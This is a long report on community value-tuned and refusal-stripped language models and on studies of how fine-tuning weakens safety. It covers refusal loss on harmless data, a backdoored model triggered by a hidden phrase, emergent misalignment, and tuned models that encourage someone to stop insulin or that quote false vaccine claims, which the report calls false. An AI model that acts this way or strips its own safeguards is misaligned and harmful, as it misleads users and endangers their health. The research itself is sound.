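Adams's non-profit organisation, the Consumer Wellness Center, released the first two models in April 2024. According to the announcement on Adams's channel, Health Ranger, training raised the score of Microsoft's small Phi-2 model from 54 to 79 on the "LLM Reality Check", the organisation's own 100-question test on subjects including medicine, history and finance. If the expected answers reflect Adams's views on medicine, a higher score could mean that the model had become less accurate. The second model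 started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Eric Hartford, an independent developer, had already altered to stop it refusing requests. It had no score yet, and according to the announcement, its first one wouldn't be impressive.

The announcement showcases the Phi-2 version with its answer to a request for a list of crimes by vaccine manufacturers. The answer includes the claims that manufacturers intentionally poisoned millions of people with mercury and that vaccines have been "proven to be dangerous and ineffective". Both claims are false, and someone who believed the second might leave a child unprotected against measles. The request implied that there were crimes to list, so asking neutrally whether a child should be vaccinated would be a fairer test. But the model added the claim that vaccines are ineffective without being asked whether they work.

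Consumer Wellness Center's *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2 q4 k m* describes a larger model, built on Mistral Nemo and meant to overcome a "pro-pharma bias" in ordinary models. The organisation says it selected more than 100 million pages of scientific papers, books, articles and transcripts, and left out user comments and chats. Better-edited sources don't make a model more accurate if the people choosing them reject mainstream medicine. The organisation claims the model outperforms much larger ones but publishes no scores.

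When Brighteon launched its Enoch model in mid-2025, it promoted an answer that called climate change a "junk science hoax", again in reply to a prompt that had assumed as much. Later that year, Brighteon said its 12-billion-parameter version cost about $2 million, far more than OpenScriptura's model. It offered the model as a free download, and a phone company was selling devices with it preinstalled. Offline use protects privacy, but it also means that nobody can correct a false medical claim in the copies people already have.

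Satoshi 7B's view of taxation is a value judgement that facts alone can't settle. Brighteon's models express a common distrust of drug companies but support it with false claims about medicine. Researchers have directly tested how far training on such claims changes a model's beliefs on other subjects.

### Hartford's argument for removing a supplier's values

Hartford explained why he makes such models in *Uncensored Models* (2023). Many open-weight chat models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and he argues that they inherited its refusals along with American popular culture and a progressive political bias. He believes that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and "every demographic and interest group" deserve models of their own. Under his solution, "composable alignment", a community would start with a model that follows instructions but has none of the supplier's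 values, then add its own.

He also argues that a novelist may need to write a convincing murderer, and that a curious person may want to know how a bomb works without intending to build one. He compares a model on his own computer to a toaster or a knife, which does what its owner wants, and the owner is responsible for the results. But he concedes that public chatbots should resist answering dangerous questions, and that OpenAI's choices are good for general purposes.

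The cases so far support part of this. R1's answers about Taiwan show that users can get a supplier's politics without asking for them, and companies successfully changed those answers. But the cases also count against Hartford's claim that builders must start with an unaligned model. Spirit of Satoshi and OpenScriptura both started from models with their suppliers' chat training, and Microsoft made R1 discuss Chinese politics while making it less likely to answer harmful requests.

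The argument from diversity also doesn't justify removing every refusal. Christians and Muslims disagree about God, and Democrats and Republicans disagree about taxes, which is a reason to let communities change a model's answers on contested subjects. But very few people in these groups want a chatbot that helps strangers make bombs. To justify removing those refusals too, Hartford has to rely on curiosity and ownership, and the comparison to a knife is a poor one because a model can give expert instructions to someone who lacks the skill to cause harm alone. He also wanted to remove biased answers, and a reader asked in the comments how he could identify them without adding a bias of his own.

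On his own blog, Hartford published an objection written by GPT-4, titled *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The objection is that an interest group that wants its own model may be a hate group or an extremist faction, and a model without refusals could help it spread misinformation, harass people or incite violence.

Brighteon did almost exactly what Hartford recommended, taking a model with its supplier's refusals removed and adding its own outlook. Hartford sees this as a community exercising its freedom, while his critics see the misuse they predicted. But Brighteon didn't need the refusals removed to spread its views, because the false vaccine claims in its announcement came from the Phi-2 version, which Hartford hadn't modified. GPT-4chan didn't need them removed either. The objection to removing refusals is therefore strongest for requests that a safety-trained model would refuse,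 such as instructions for a weapon, and weaker for propaganda, which a group can teach a model by training it on its own writing.

Hugging Face hosted over 6,000 models with their refusals removed in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). The count doesn't show how many belong to communities that then added their own values, as Hartford hoped, and how many were simply meant to answer anything.

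## What value training does to safety behaviour

Hartford deliberately trained his models to stop refusing requests. Most people who tune a model's values have no such aim, but their training can still make the model less safe. Fine-tuning on unrelated material may weaken the model's earlier safety training, or the new values may themselves lead to harmful answers.

This difference determines what a builder has to change. A church whose model has lost its refusals can train the model to refuse again without changing the doctrine it teaches. But if the doctrine is producing the harmful answers, the church has to change what it trains the model on.

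### Refusals lost to harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when nobody intends it to. They fine-tuned two models with extensive safety training, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5, meaning the model did what the user asked.

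| Training data | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. The new training may overwrite the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or a model that sees only examples of helpfulness may learn to put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety more. Refusals were consistently weaker for some kinds of request, including malware, fraud and political campaigning, and the last should concern anyone who tunes a model for a political movement.

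Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers was 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, 21.8% with 250 refusals mixed in, and 22.1% with 1,000, which was still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Later work found that the damage varies. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) lists a toxicity rate of 4.1% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 7.3% for a copy that was trained further, close to the 7.8% for the version Meta had only pretrained. But the rate for the chat version of Llama 2 7B fell from 6.3% to 5.8% after training on Dolly, the same data that had weakened its refusals in Qi and colleagues' test. Fine-tuning can apparently make a model more willing to help with harmful requests without making its language more toxic.

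Zhang's *Beyond Creed* cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which training models to play characters weakened their safety substantially, and more for some characters than others. Value tuning often gives a model something like a character, so developers who use it can't assume that their safety results will match those for Alpaca.

### Training on 154 value profiles

The largest direct test of value training comes from Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B to express 154 different sets of priorities, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Schwartz proposed that people across cultures share ten values and differ in how important they consider each one. The values fall into four groups:

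- Openness to change: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty) and hedonism (pleasure).
- Self-enhancement: achievement (success by society's standards) and power (status, and control over people and resources).
- Conservation: security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint from breaking norms or upsetting others) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion).
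- Self-transcendence: benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (tolerance and concern for all people and for nature).

A profile scores each value from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Choi and colleagues wrote 14 extreme profiles. Ten gave one value a 6 and all the others a 1, and the other four gave every value in a group a 6 and the rest a 1. For each extreme profile, they added the ten most similar profiles from European Social Survey respondents, which gave them 140 realistic profiles as well.

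They used a training method from Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, and about 8,000 short arguments for and against proposals on social issues. Each argument carries labels for the values it expresses. In the first stage, the model learns which arguments a person with the profile would make. The software finds the lowest score that the profile gives to any value in the argument:

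m = min(v₁, v₂, …)

If m reaches a set threshold, the model learns to write "I would say", followed by the argument. Otherwise it learns to write "I would not say". Suppose an argument appeals to security and tradition, which score 5 and 2 in the profile. Then m is 2, and with a threshold of 3 the model would learn to reject the argument.

In the second stage, the model learns to rate how much an argument is like it, on a six-point scale from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". The software rounds fractional scores in the survey profiles up or down at random, with odds set by the fraction, so 5.2 becomes 5 four times in five and 6 otherwise.

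Training each model took about four hours on one graphics card. Afterwards, the models' answers to a standard values questionnaire were closer to the target profiles than those of a model given the profile in its prompt (average error of 0.076 versus 0.108).

### More toxic text from clean examples

Choi and colleagues then gave the models 3,000 sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text and collected ten completions of each. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the completions. In a second test, they used 17,700 openings that mention people from groups society often looks down on, and measured how many completions were negative about those people.

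| Version of Llama 2 7B | Openings with at least one toxic completion | Negative completions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 17.02% | 7.59% |
| Trained on Alpaca | 4.89% | 15.85% |
| Trained on Dolly | 5.92% | 15.48% |
| Trained to correct grammar | 5.16% | 11.66% |
| Trained to summarise dialogues | 17.61% | 22.44% |
| Value profile in the prompt only | 17.71% | 16.31% |
| Value training (average of 154 models) | 30.93% | 18.49% |

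The figure of 30.93% doesn't mean that nearly a third of everything the models wrote was toxic, because one bad completion in ten is enough to count. If every completion had the same chance p of being toxic, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.3093

which gives p ≈ 3.6%, against 1.8% for the untouched model. The true shares are higher if the toxic completions were concentrated on certain openings.

The models didn't learn this from toxic examples. Only five of the more than 8,000 arguments contained text that the classifier scored above 50% for toxicity, and none contained text that scored above 70%. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models wrote what people with those values might write.

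This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the average covers both profiles that put power first and profiles that put universalism first. The increase may come from something they share. All 154 models learned to take sides on controversial issues in the first person. One of the published toxic completions reads like an angry post on a web forum, and a model trained to write as someone with opinions may draw on the large amount of angry writing in its pretraining data. Training another copy on the same arguments, with "I would say" and "I would not say" assigned at random, would help separate the effect of the values from that of the format.

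The low toxicity scores after Alpaca training are also hard to interpret, because shorter completions leave less room for toxic content. In one published example, the models trained on Alpaca, on grammar and on dialogue summaries all finished the sentence with "if it's true" and stopped, while the model without fine-tuning wrote a paragraph.

Choi and colleagues repeated the second test on two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 56 profiles each. Value training raised the share of negative completions from 6.82% to 19.58% in the 1-billion-parameter model, but only from 16.77% to 17.98% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

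### Did the starting model have any safety training?

Meta released Llama 2 in a pretrained version and a chat version. According to *Llama 2* (2023), only the chat version went through safety training, and developers should add protections before deploying the pretrained one. On a test of hateful text, 21.25% of the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model's output was toxic, compared with 0.00% for the chat model.

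Choi and colleagues' starting model must be the pretrained version, because they call it "vanilla" and list it under "no fine-tuning". Its behaviour confirms this, as it fully complied with 65% of the requests about adult content in Qi and colleagues' set of harmful requests, 51% of those about political campaigning and 40% of those about deception. Before further training, Llama's chat model had complied with only one of the set's 330 requests (0.3%). The two teams used different judge models, but that couldn't explain such a large gap.

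The experiment therefore shows a model learning to write more toxic text rather than losing safety training, so it doesn't show how much the same profiles would weaken a chat model's refusals. Training on Alpaca reduced toxic completions in the pretrained Llama 2 but increased harmful answers in the chat version. The tests differ, but the same data can plausibly make a pretrained model less toxic and a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

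Choi and colleagues also say that value-trained models are more prone to harmful behaviour than untuned ones. That holds for completing sentences, but their results for harmful requests differ. For each of three categories of harm, they tested the 11 models whose profiles put most weight on the value most closely linked to it. These models fully complied with 56% of requests about adult content, 41% of those about deception and 32% of those about political campaigning. Only the deception figure was higher than the untuned model's, by one percentage point.

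### Which values went with which harms

Choi and colleagues found these links by testing the 154 models on the requests from Qi and colleagues and another 700 harmful instructions in 14 categories. They then ran a regression across the models to see whether a higher score for a value went with more harmful answers. The table lists the links they highlight.

| Value | More harmful answers | Fewer harmful answers |
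|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
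| Security | | Financial advice, including fraud |

Some of these links match research on people. For example, surveys have linked valuing power to approval of violence between people, and valuing universalism to political activism. Models can apparently use even a kind-sounding value to justify harm. When asked for posts glorifying violence, one model that put universalism first argued that violence is sometimes necessary for justice.

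Other links are harder to explain, as Choi and colleagues say of the one between universalism and deception. Ten values and 25 categories give 250 possible links, so about 12 would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

The training data may explain other results. Arguments that appealed to power were often about the need to prevent violence, which could be why models trained to value power gave fewer violent answers. One debate involving the value of stimulation was about police entrapment, and both sides took a hard line on crime. A different set of arguments might have linked the same values to different harms.

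Choi and colleagues also tried to reduce the harms with a prompt. They told the model that it might value self-direction, for example, but asked it to "please disregard this value in this particular context". They compared this with an ordinary instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. The table shows how often the value-trained models fully complied with harmful requests.

| Harm and linked value | No added prompt | Safety prompt | "Disregard" prompt |
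|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | 56% | 26% | 13% |
| Deception (universalism) | 41% | 25% | 25% |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | 32% | 17% | 15% |

The "disregard" prompt worked at least as well as the safety prompt, even though it doesn't mention safety. But it also reduced compliance with requests for adult content from 65% to 54% in the untouched model, which hadn't been trained to value self-direction. Telling a model to disregard something may make it more cautious in general. Telling the self-direction models to disregard tradition instead would show whether it matters which value the prompt names.

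### Honesty, creativity and flattery

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, included models that already refused some requests, so training could reduce those refusals. They used eight versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo, three of which had only been pretrained. They taught each version 15 values, one at a time, including honesty, privacy, justice, humour and deception. Some of the values were therefore closer to manners than to moral or political beliefs.

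The researchers took pairs of answers from four public preference datasets and had a Mistral model label the values in each answer. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it, and marked that answer as better even if the original raters had preferred the other. They then trained with DPO and LoRA, using from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

Arora and colleagues tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions. On average, training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made refusals more common, while training for violence or deception made them rarer. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more. One possible reason is that a model trained to be creative treats more requests as invitations to write fiction. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's testers could reliably get content that an early version of the model would otherwise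 refuse by asking for a song, story or poem.

Deception appeared in fewer than 10% of the ordinary answers from models trained for it, and those with chat training more often expressed transparency and accountability. A builder who checked only ordinary answers for a new value could therefore miss a change in refusals.

These results don't isolate the effect of value training, because the models also had a system prompt telling them to express the value. In models with chat training, most of the change came from the prompt. OLMo 2's chat version expressed the target value in 2.7% of answers with neither value training nor the prompt, 3.9% with the training alone, 53.8% with the prompt alone and 56.4% with both. Some of the preference data also came from datasets made to teach safety, so the pairs for privacy or legality may have included many refusals.

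Training on any of the 15 values made the models more likely to express empathy and to validate the user, treating the user's feelings and opinions as legitimate. The Mistral chat model trained for humour even claimed to have a physical body. Arora and colleagues describe the models as more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether the models agreed with users who were wrong. A warmer manner might suit a pastoral chatbot, but not if it reassures someone who is about to make a serious mistake.

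General ability barely changed. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics stayed almost the same, and TruthfulQA scores rose for some models and fell for others.

### The same safety rules as a creed

The wording of safety training can matter too. Zhang showed this by fine-tuning chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on different versions of the same rules. Each training set had only 130 examples, 100 of them refusals. In three of the sets, the other 30 were ordinary helpful answers. The fourth replaced 20 of those helpful answers with statements of belief.

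The first set of examples came from a teacher model that followed 12 plain rules, such as not helping with fraud. For the second set, the teacher followed the same rules presented as the commandments of an invented religion, the faith of the Borrowed Spark. The set with statements of belief used the same creed and added examples in which the model described its nature and worldview. The last set kept the firm tone and the commitments but removed the religion and the talk of identity. The table shows how often each model refused the 320 requests in HarmBench.

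| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 57.8% | 59.4% | 50.9% |
| Plain rules | 64.1% | 61.3% | 52.8% |
| Creed | 67.8% | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Creed with statements of belief | 63.7% | 63.4% | 54.1% |
| Firm tone, no identity | 74.4% | 74.1% | 76.9% |

The version without identity gained 19.1 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the creed version. Its answers were also shorter and more direct, so its larger gain may come from plainer refusals rather than the absence of religion. Statements of belief added little on Qwen and seemed to do harm on the other two models.

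The best version of Qwen refused about 47 more requests than the original, but about 34 of those were for copyrighted text. Its refusal rate for the most straightforward harmful requests rose only from 91.2% to 93.7%. Llama's improvement was more useful, because its refusal rate for those requests rose from 87.4% to 98.1%.

MMLU scores for the four versions of each model differed by no more than 0.24 points. Zhang takes this as evidence that the best version doesn't refuse too much, but a multiple-choice exam can't show that. Some of the refusals Zhang counted on Gemma were confused requests for more information.

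The creed's results are mildly encouraging for people building religious models. Religious language didn't stop the models from learning to refuse, and a small church could write 100 refusals. But the invented religion consisted almost entirely of safety rules. Most of a real catechism is about other things, so a model trained on it alone would see few refusals.

### Finding the cause in a finished model

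Removing refusals on purpose takes very little effort. Qi and colleagues undid most of the safety training in both models they tested with very few examples, at trivial cost, and the models remained competent at ordinary tasks. This worked on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private didn't prevent it. They also made a model that refused nearly all the harmful requests in the standard test but complied with most of them when a hidden phrase was present. Passing such a test therefore doesn't prove that a model from an untrusted builder is safe.

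When a builder is honest, a control model tuned on neutral examples, like AtakanTekparmak's secular one, can separate forgetting from the effect of the values. It splits the change in harmful output H into two parts:

H(values) − H(base) = [H(control) − H(base)] + [H(values) − H(control)]

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning in general, and the second is the effect of the values. In Choi and colleagues' results, value training raised the rate of toxic completions by 13.9 points, but the split between the two effects depends greatly on the control. With the dialogue summaries as the control, fine-tuning in general accounts for 0.6 points and the values for 13.3, compared with −12.1 and 26.0 with Alpaca.

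A good control should therefore match the value data in length, format and language. Microsoft's harm tests compared R1 1776 with the original R1 but not with a neutrally tuned copy, so they can't show how much of the small difference came from each of the two causes. For a model like OpenScriptura's, the control could be another copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same number of Portuguese questions and answers about gardening or car repair, at about the same low cost.

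## How narrow training spreads to other beliefs

A control model also helps measure spread, the change in a model's answers on subjects outside its training examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained models on economics alone, and the models' answers on crime, the environment and culture moved in the same political direction. They call this ideological generalisation. Most of their experiments used GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, but they repeated the main ones on the open-weight Gemma 3.

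### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues began with 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. Claude Opus 4 wrote three answers to each: one from a right-leaning school of economics, one from a left-leaning school and one balanced. On the tax question, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, and the left-leaning one favours taxing capital gains and wealth. All the answers read like a dry textbook. The researchers told Claude to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

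The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked it about other subjects. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). For a question p and an ideological dimension k, such as social values, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, tuned) − s̄ₖ(p, base)

where s̄ₖ is a model's average score over several replies to the same question. On criminal justice, the original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.65. After right-leaning economics training the average was about 0.33, which gives a shift of 0.33 − 0.65 = −0.32. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift is reliably different from zero.

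| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Neutral questions about hobbies | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Both slanted models moved in the expected direction in all ten political and cultural categories, by an average of 0.20 each. The balanced model, which serves as a control, moved by −0.11 on criminal justice. About a third of the right-leaning model's shift there may therefore come from training on economics of any kind, and the other −0.21 from the slant.

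Data on everyday topics had similar effects. Models trained on slanted answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance moved about three quarters as far as those trained on academic economics. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers about workplace policy, which tended to attribute problems to systemic causes, moved it about 90% as far left as training on the left-leaning economics data did.

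Claude wrote all of this data, so Graham and colleagues also trained on questions and answers published by think tanks. Training on material from the Heritage Foundation and two similar organisations moved the average by −0.07, and training on material from two left-leaning think tanks moved it by +0.11. These results are relevant to movements that train models on their own publications, but the think-tank texts were openly political, so they were a weaker test of spread.

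### Training compared with examples in a prompt

GPT-4.1 already contains associations between economic and social views, and a prompt might bring them out as well as training does. To check, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. They call the difference between the two shifts amplification:

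amplification = Δ(trained) − Δ(prompted)

On new economics questions, prompting produced a shift of −0.21, most of the −0.26 shift seen after right-leaning training. On criminal justice, the trained model moved right in this comparison (−0.31), while the prompted model moved slightly left (+0.11). The amplification, which is the trained model's shift minus the prompted model's, was therefore −0.42.

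Left-leaning training added much less beyond the effect of prompting. On criminal justice, training moved answers by +0.18 and prompting by +0.19, and training did not exceed prompting by more than 0.10 in any category. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so five left-leaning examples in a prompt may be enough to strengthen that tendency. The trained models learned from 200 examples and the prompted ones saw five, so some of the amplification could come from the amount of data instead of the method.

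Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a low-compute way to preview what training will do. It would have worked well for the left-leaning data, but for the right-leaning data it got the direction of the shift on crime wrong.

### Extreme answers from mild examples

The researchers also wrote 85 questions meant to draw out hard-right views and 85 meant to draw out hard-left ones. A judge model scored the replies from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

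| Training data | Hard-right test | Hard-left test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Preference for country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Preference for pop and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Some of the replies are alarming. A right-leaning model with a more conversational style claimed that genes explain most of the gap between Black and white Americans' IQ scores, which the evidence does not support. Others are weaker evidence. The left-leaning model argued that "nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains", but the user had asked for the strongest case for violent revolution.

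Training on balanced economics raised the hard-right score from 0.09 to 0.28, the same rise as after right-leaning economics, so the rise doesn't show that right-leaning content made the model extreme. The right-leaning model also became more extreme on the hard-left test. All three economics datasets consist of direct answers in an academic tone, and training on them may have made GPT-4.1 more willing to accept a leading question's premise. That would resemble the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues saw after training on harmless instructions. However, the two trained models scored differently in a second run, which used five replies per question instead of three. The hard-right scores were 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 for the balanced model and 0.40 for the right-leaning one.

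Training on a preference for country music had a much larger effect. The training set contained 100 short questions about musical taste, with answers such as "Country every time", and didn't mention politics. The resulting model scored 0.65 on the hard-right test. The pop and hip-hop model, trained on equally blunt answers, scored only 0.28, so bluntness alone can't explain the country-music model's score. On the Political Compass, the country-music model moved from −8.38 to +3.38 on the economic scale and from −8.10 to +6.10 on the social scale. Its closest match on a German voting-advice questionnaire changed from the Greens to the far-right AfD.

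A few of the country-music answers expressed moral attitudes, for example by recommending songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy". The model may have learned as much from these attitudes as from the choice of genre.

### Food safety and dangerous beliefs

The effect extends beyond politics. Graham and colleagues trained three more copies of GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about food safety. One learned scientific answers, another accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, and the third false advice, such as trusting smell over a thermometer.

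The wellness voice made answers more credulous about health (by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1), pet care (0.41) and even architecture (0.53). It also raised the score by 0.27 on neutral questions about hobbies. The judge scored the answers' style of reasoning, not their accuracy, so part of the increase comes from the magazine voice itself spreading.

A separate test gives better evidence of harm. In its 40 prompts, users describe dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and each response is scored from 0 (the model agrees) to 1 (it firmly pushes back). The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, the scientific model 0.82, the wellness model 0.58 and the false-advice model 0.10. In one prompt, a user with type 1 diabetes had stopped taking insulin, which can be fatal, because of "blocked chakras", and the false-advice model encouraged the belief.

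The model trained on right-leaning business advice scored 0.51, lower than the wellness model, although its examples had nothing to do with health. The left-leaning business model scored 0.73. Graham and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Almost none of these changes would have shown up in a test of ability. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the original model scored 94.6%, the right-leaning economics model 94.1% and the country-music model 95.5%. Only the false-advice model dropped by more than a percentage point, to 78.4%.

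### Weaker results on an open-weight model

Graham and colleagues used LoRA to train Gemma 3 12B on the same data. The original Gemma averaged 0.582 on the left-right scale, where higher scores are further left. Training on left-leaning economics answers raised the average by 0.087, while training on right-leaning ones lowered it by 0.039 to 0.543, still slightly left of the midpoint. Balanced economics answers lowered it by 0.060, more than the right-leaning ones did. Gemma started on the left, so the balanced answers may simply have pulled it towards the centre.

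The slant was clearer when the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The original Gemma chose the left-leaning answer 38.6% of the time, the balanced model 32.1% and the right-leaning model 20.7%. The evidence that right-leaning economics spreads to Gemma's other beliefs therefore depends on how the question is asked. The left-leaning model, however, moved in the expected direction on both tests.

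Other open-weight models show a similar spread after openly political training. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models on one topic at a time, such as race or immigration, and found that the models' positions on other topics also shifted. Freezing internal units that the topics shared reduced this spread by 20% on average.

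A simpler remedy is to dilute the training data. Graham and colleagues retrained the economics versions of GPT-4.1 after adding 200 everyday and programming questions, with the original model's answers, to the training data. The right-leaning model's average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.02, and only its answers on the environment and science still differed reliably from the original's. The left-leaning model's shift halved, from +0.20 to +0.10, and its answers still differed in all ten categories. The researchers suggest that dilution works better when the training opposes GPT-4.1's existing lean.

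### Sports teams and scrambled politics

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to prefer country music made it much more conservative. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested whether a preference for sports teams from the American South would have a similar effect on the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B. Each training example was a question about the model's favourite team, answered with a team's name. One version was trained on 99 Southern teams and the other on 98 teams from coastal states, which Terry expected to make it more liberal.

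Terry then asked the models for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions. On eight of them, the original Qwen gave one number a probability of at least 95%. Both tuned versions spread their answers over a wider range, and they resembled each other more than they resembled Southern or coastal voters. Their answers supported gun rights more than the original's did, but also supported abortion. Their ratings of support for gay marriage were sometimes 1, while the original's were almost always 9.

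When Terry asked the models to explain their unusual ratings, some of the explanations contradicted the ratings. After giving gay marriage a 1, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it should have been a 9, and once called marriage equality "a basic human right". Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions that the original model avoids, or may have become less coherent and produced noise.

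The training data probably explains much of the contrast with the music experiment. The country-music data had 100 different questions, and many answers gave reasons that revealed something about the speaker. Terry's examples repeated one question, and a team's name is weak evidence of a fan's politics. Terry also used a learning rate 20 times the one Graham and colleagues used on Gemma, which could have damaged the model more. Terry reports no test of general ability that would help show whether it did.

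### Insecure code and one man's biography

Earlier experiments had produced larger changes in model behavior. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects had the same effect. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects didn't make the model malicious, so the cause was the bad content and not fine-tuning in general.

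Most communities would not knowingly train a model on bad advice. Wang and colleagues also trained models on text written by people, which caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Further training on about 200 harmless examples reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

Such repairs may be less reliable than they look. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

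Training on harmless facts can also change a model's character. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on answers that were each harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler's life, and the model began to identify itself as Hitler. Training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. AtakanTekparmak's models, which learned religious habits and then spoke as believers, fit the same pattern.

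### A new identity, an association or noise

If a model really had adopted a new identity, it should give compatible answers each time someone asks the same question. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested this by asking each model 175 questions 20 times. They chose clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that ambiguity or indifference would not explain a contradiction. A judge model sorted the replies into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together, and the researchers calculated

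H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of replies in group k. If ten replies take one position and ten take an incompatible one, H is log 2, or about 0.69. Raising e to the power H turns this back into an effective number of positions, in this case 2.

Ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 1.06 positions per question. The insecure-code model averaged about 2.4 (H = 0.89) and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. It had also lost 16 points on arithmetic, so general damage to the model may account for some of the contradictions. The left-leaning and right-leaning economics models and the Hitler model also contradicted themselves more than the original GPT-4.1, though their arithmetic scores hadn't fallen.

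The Hitler model often answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as the chancellor of Germany, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" Adopting Hitler's identity would not explain why the model assigned that identity to the user, so it had probably learned to bring up Hitler in response to any question about who someone is.

A similar association may explain part of the political spread. The right-leaning economics models became slightly more likely to choose "right" over "left" in questions about physical directions, and the left-leaning ones did the opposite, even though these questions have nothing to do with political values.

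Training two models on opposing data helps to separate a learned direction from a general disturbance. If the left-leaning and right-leaning versions shift by Δ(L) and Δ(R), then

shared change = [Δ(L) + Δ(R)] / 2

directional change = [Δ(L) − Δ(R)] / 2

For GPT-4.1 trained on economics, the averages of +0.20 and −0.20 give no shared change and a directional change of 0.20. For Gemma, the shared change is 0.024 and the directional change is 0.063. Terry's Southern and coastal models shifted in the same direction, so most of their change was shared. A shared change isn't always noise, because both models could have learned the same new habit, such as stating opinions.

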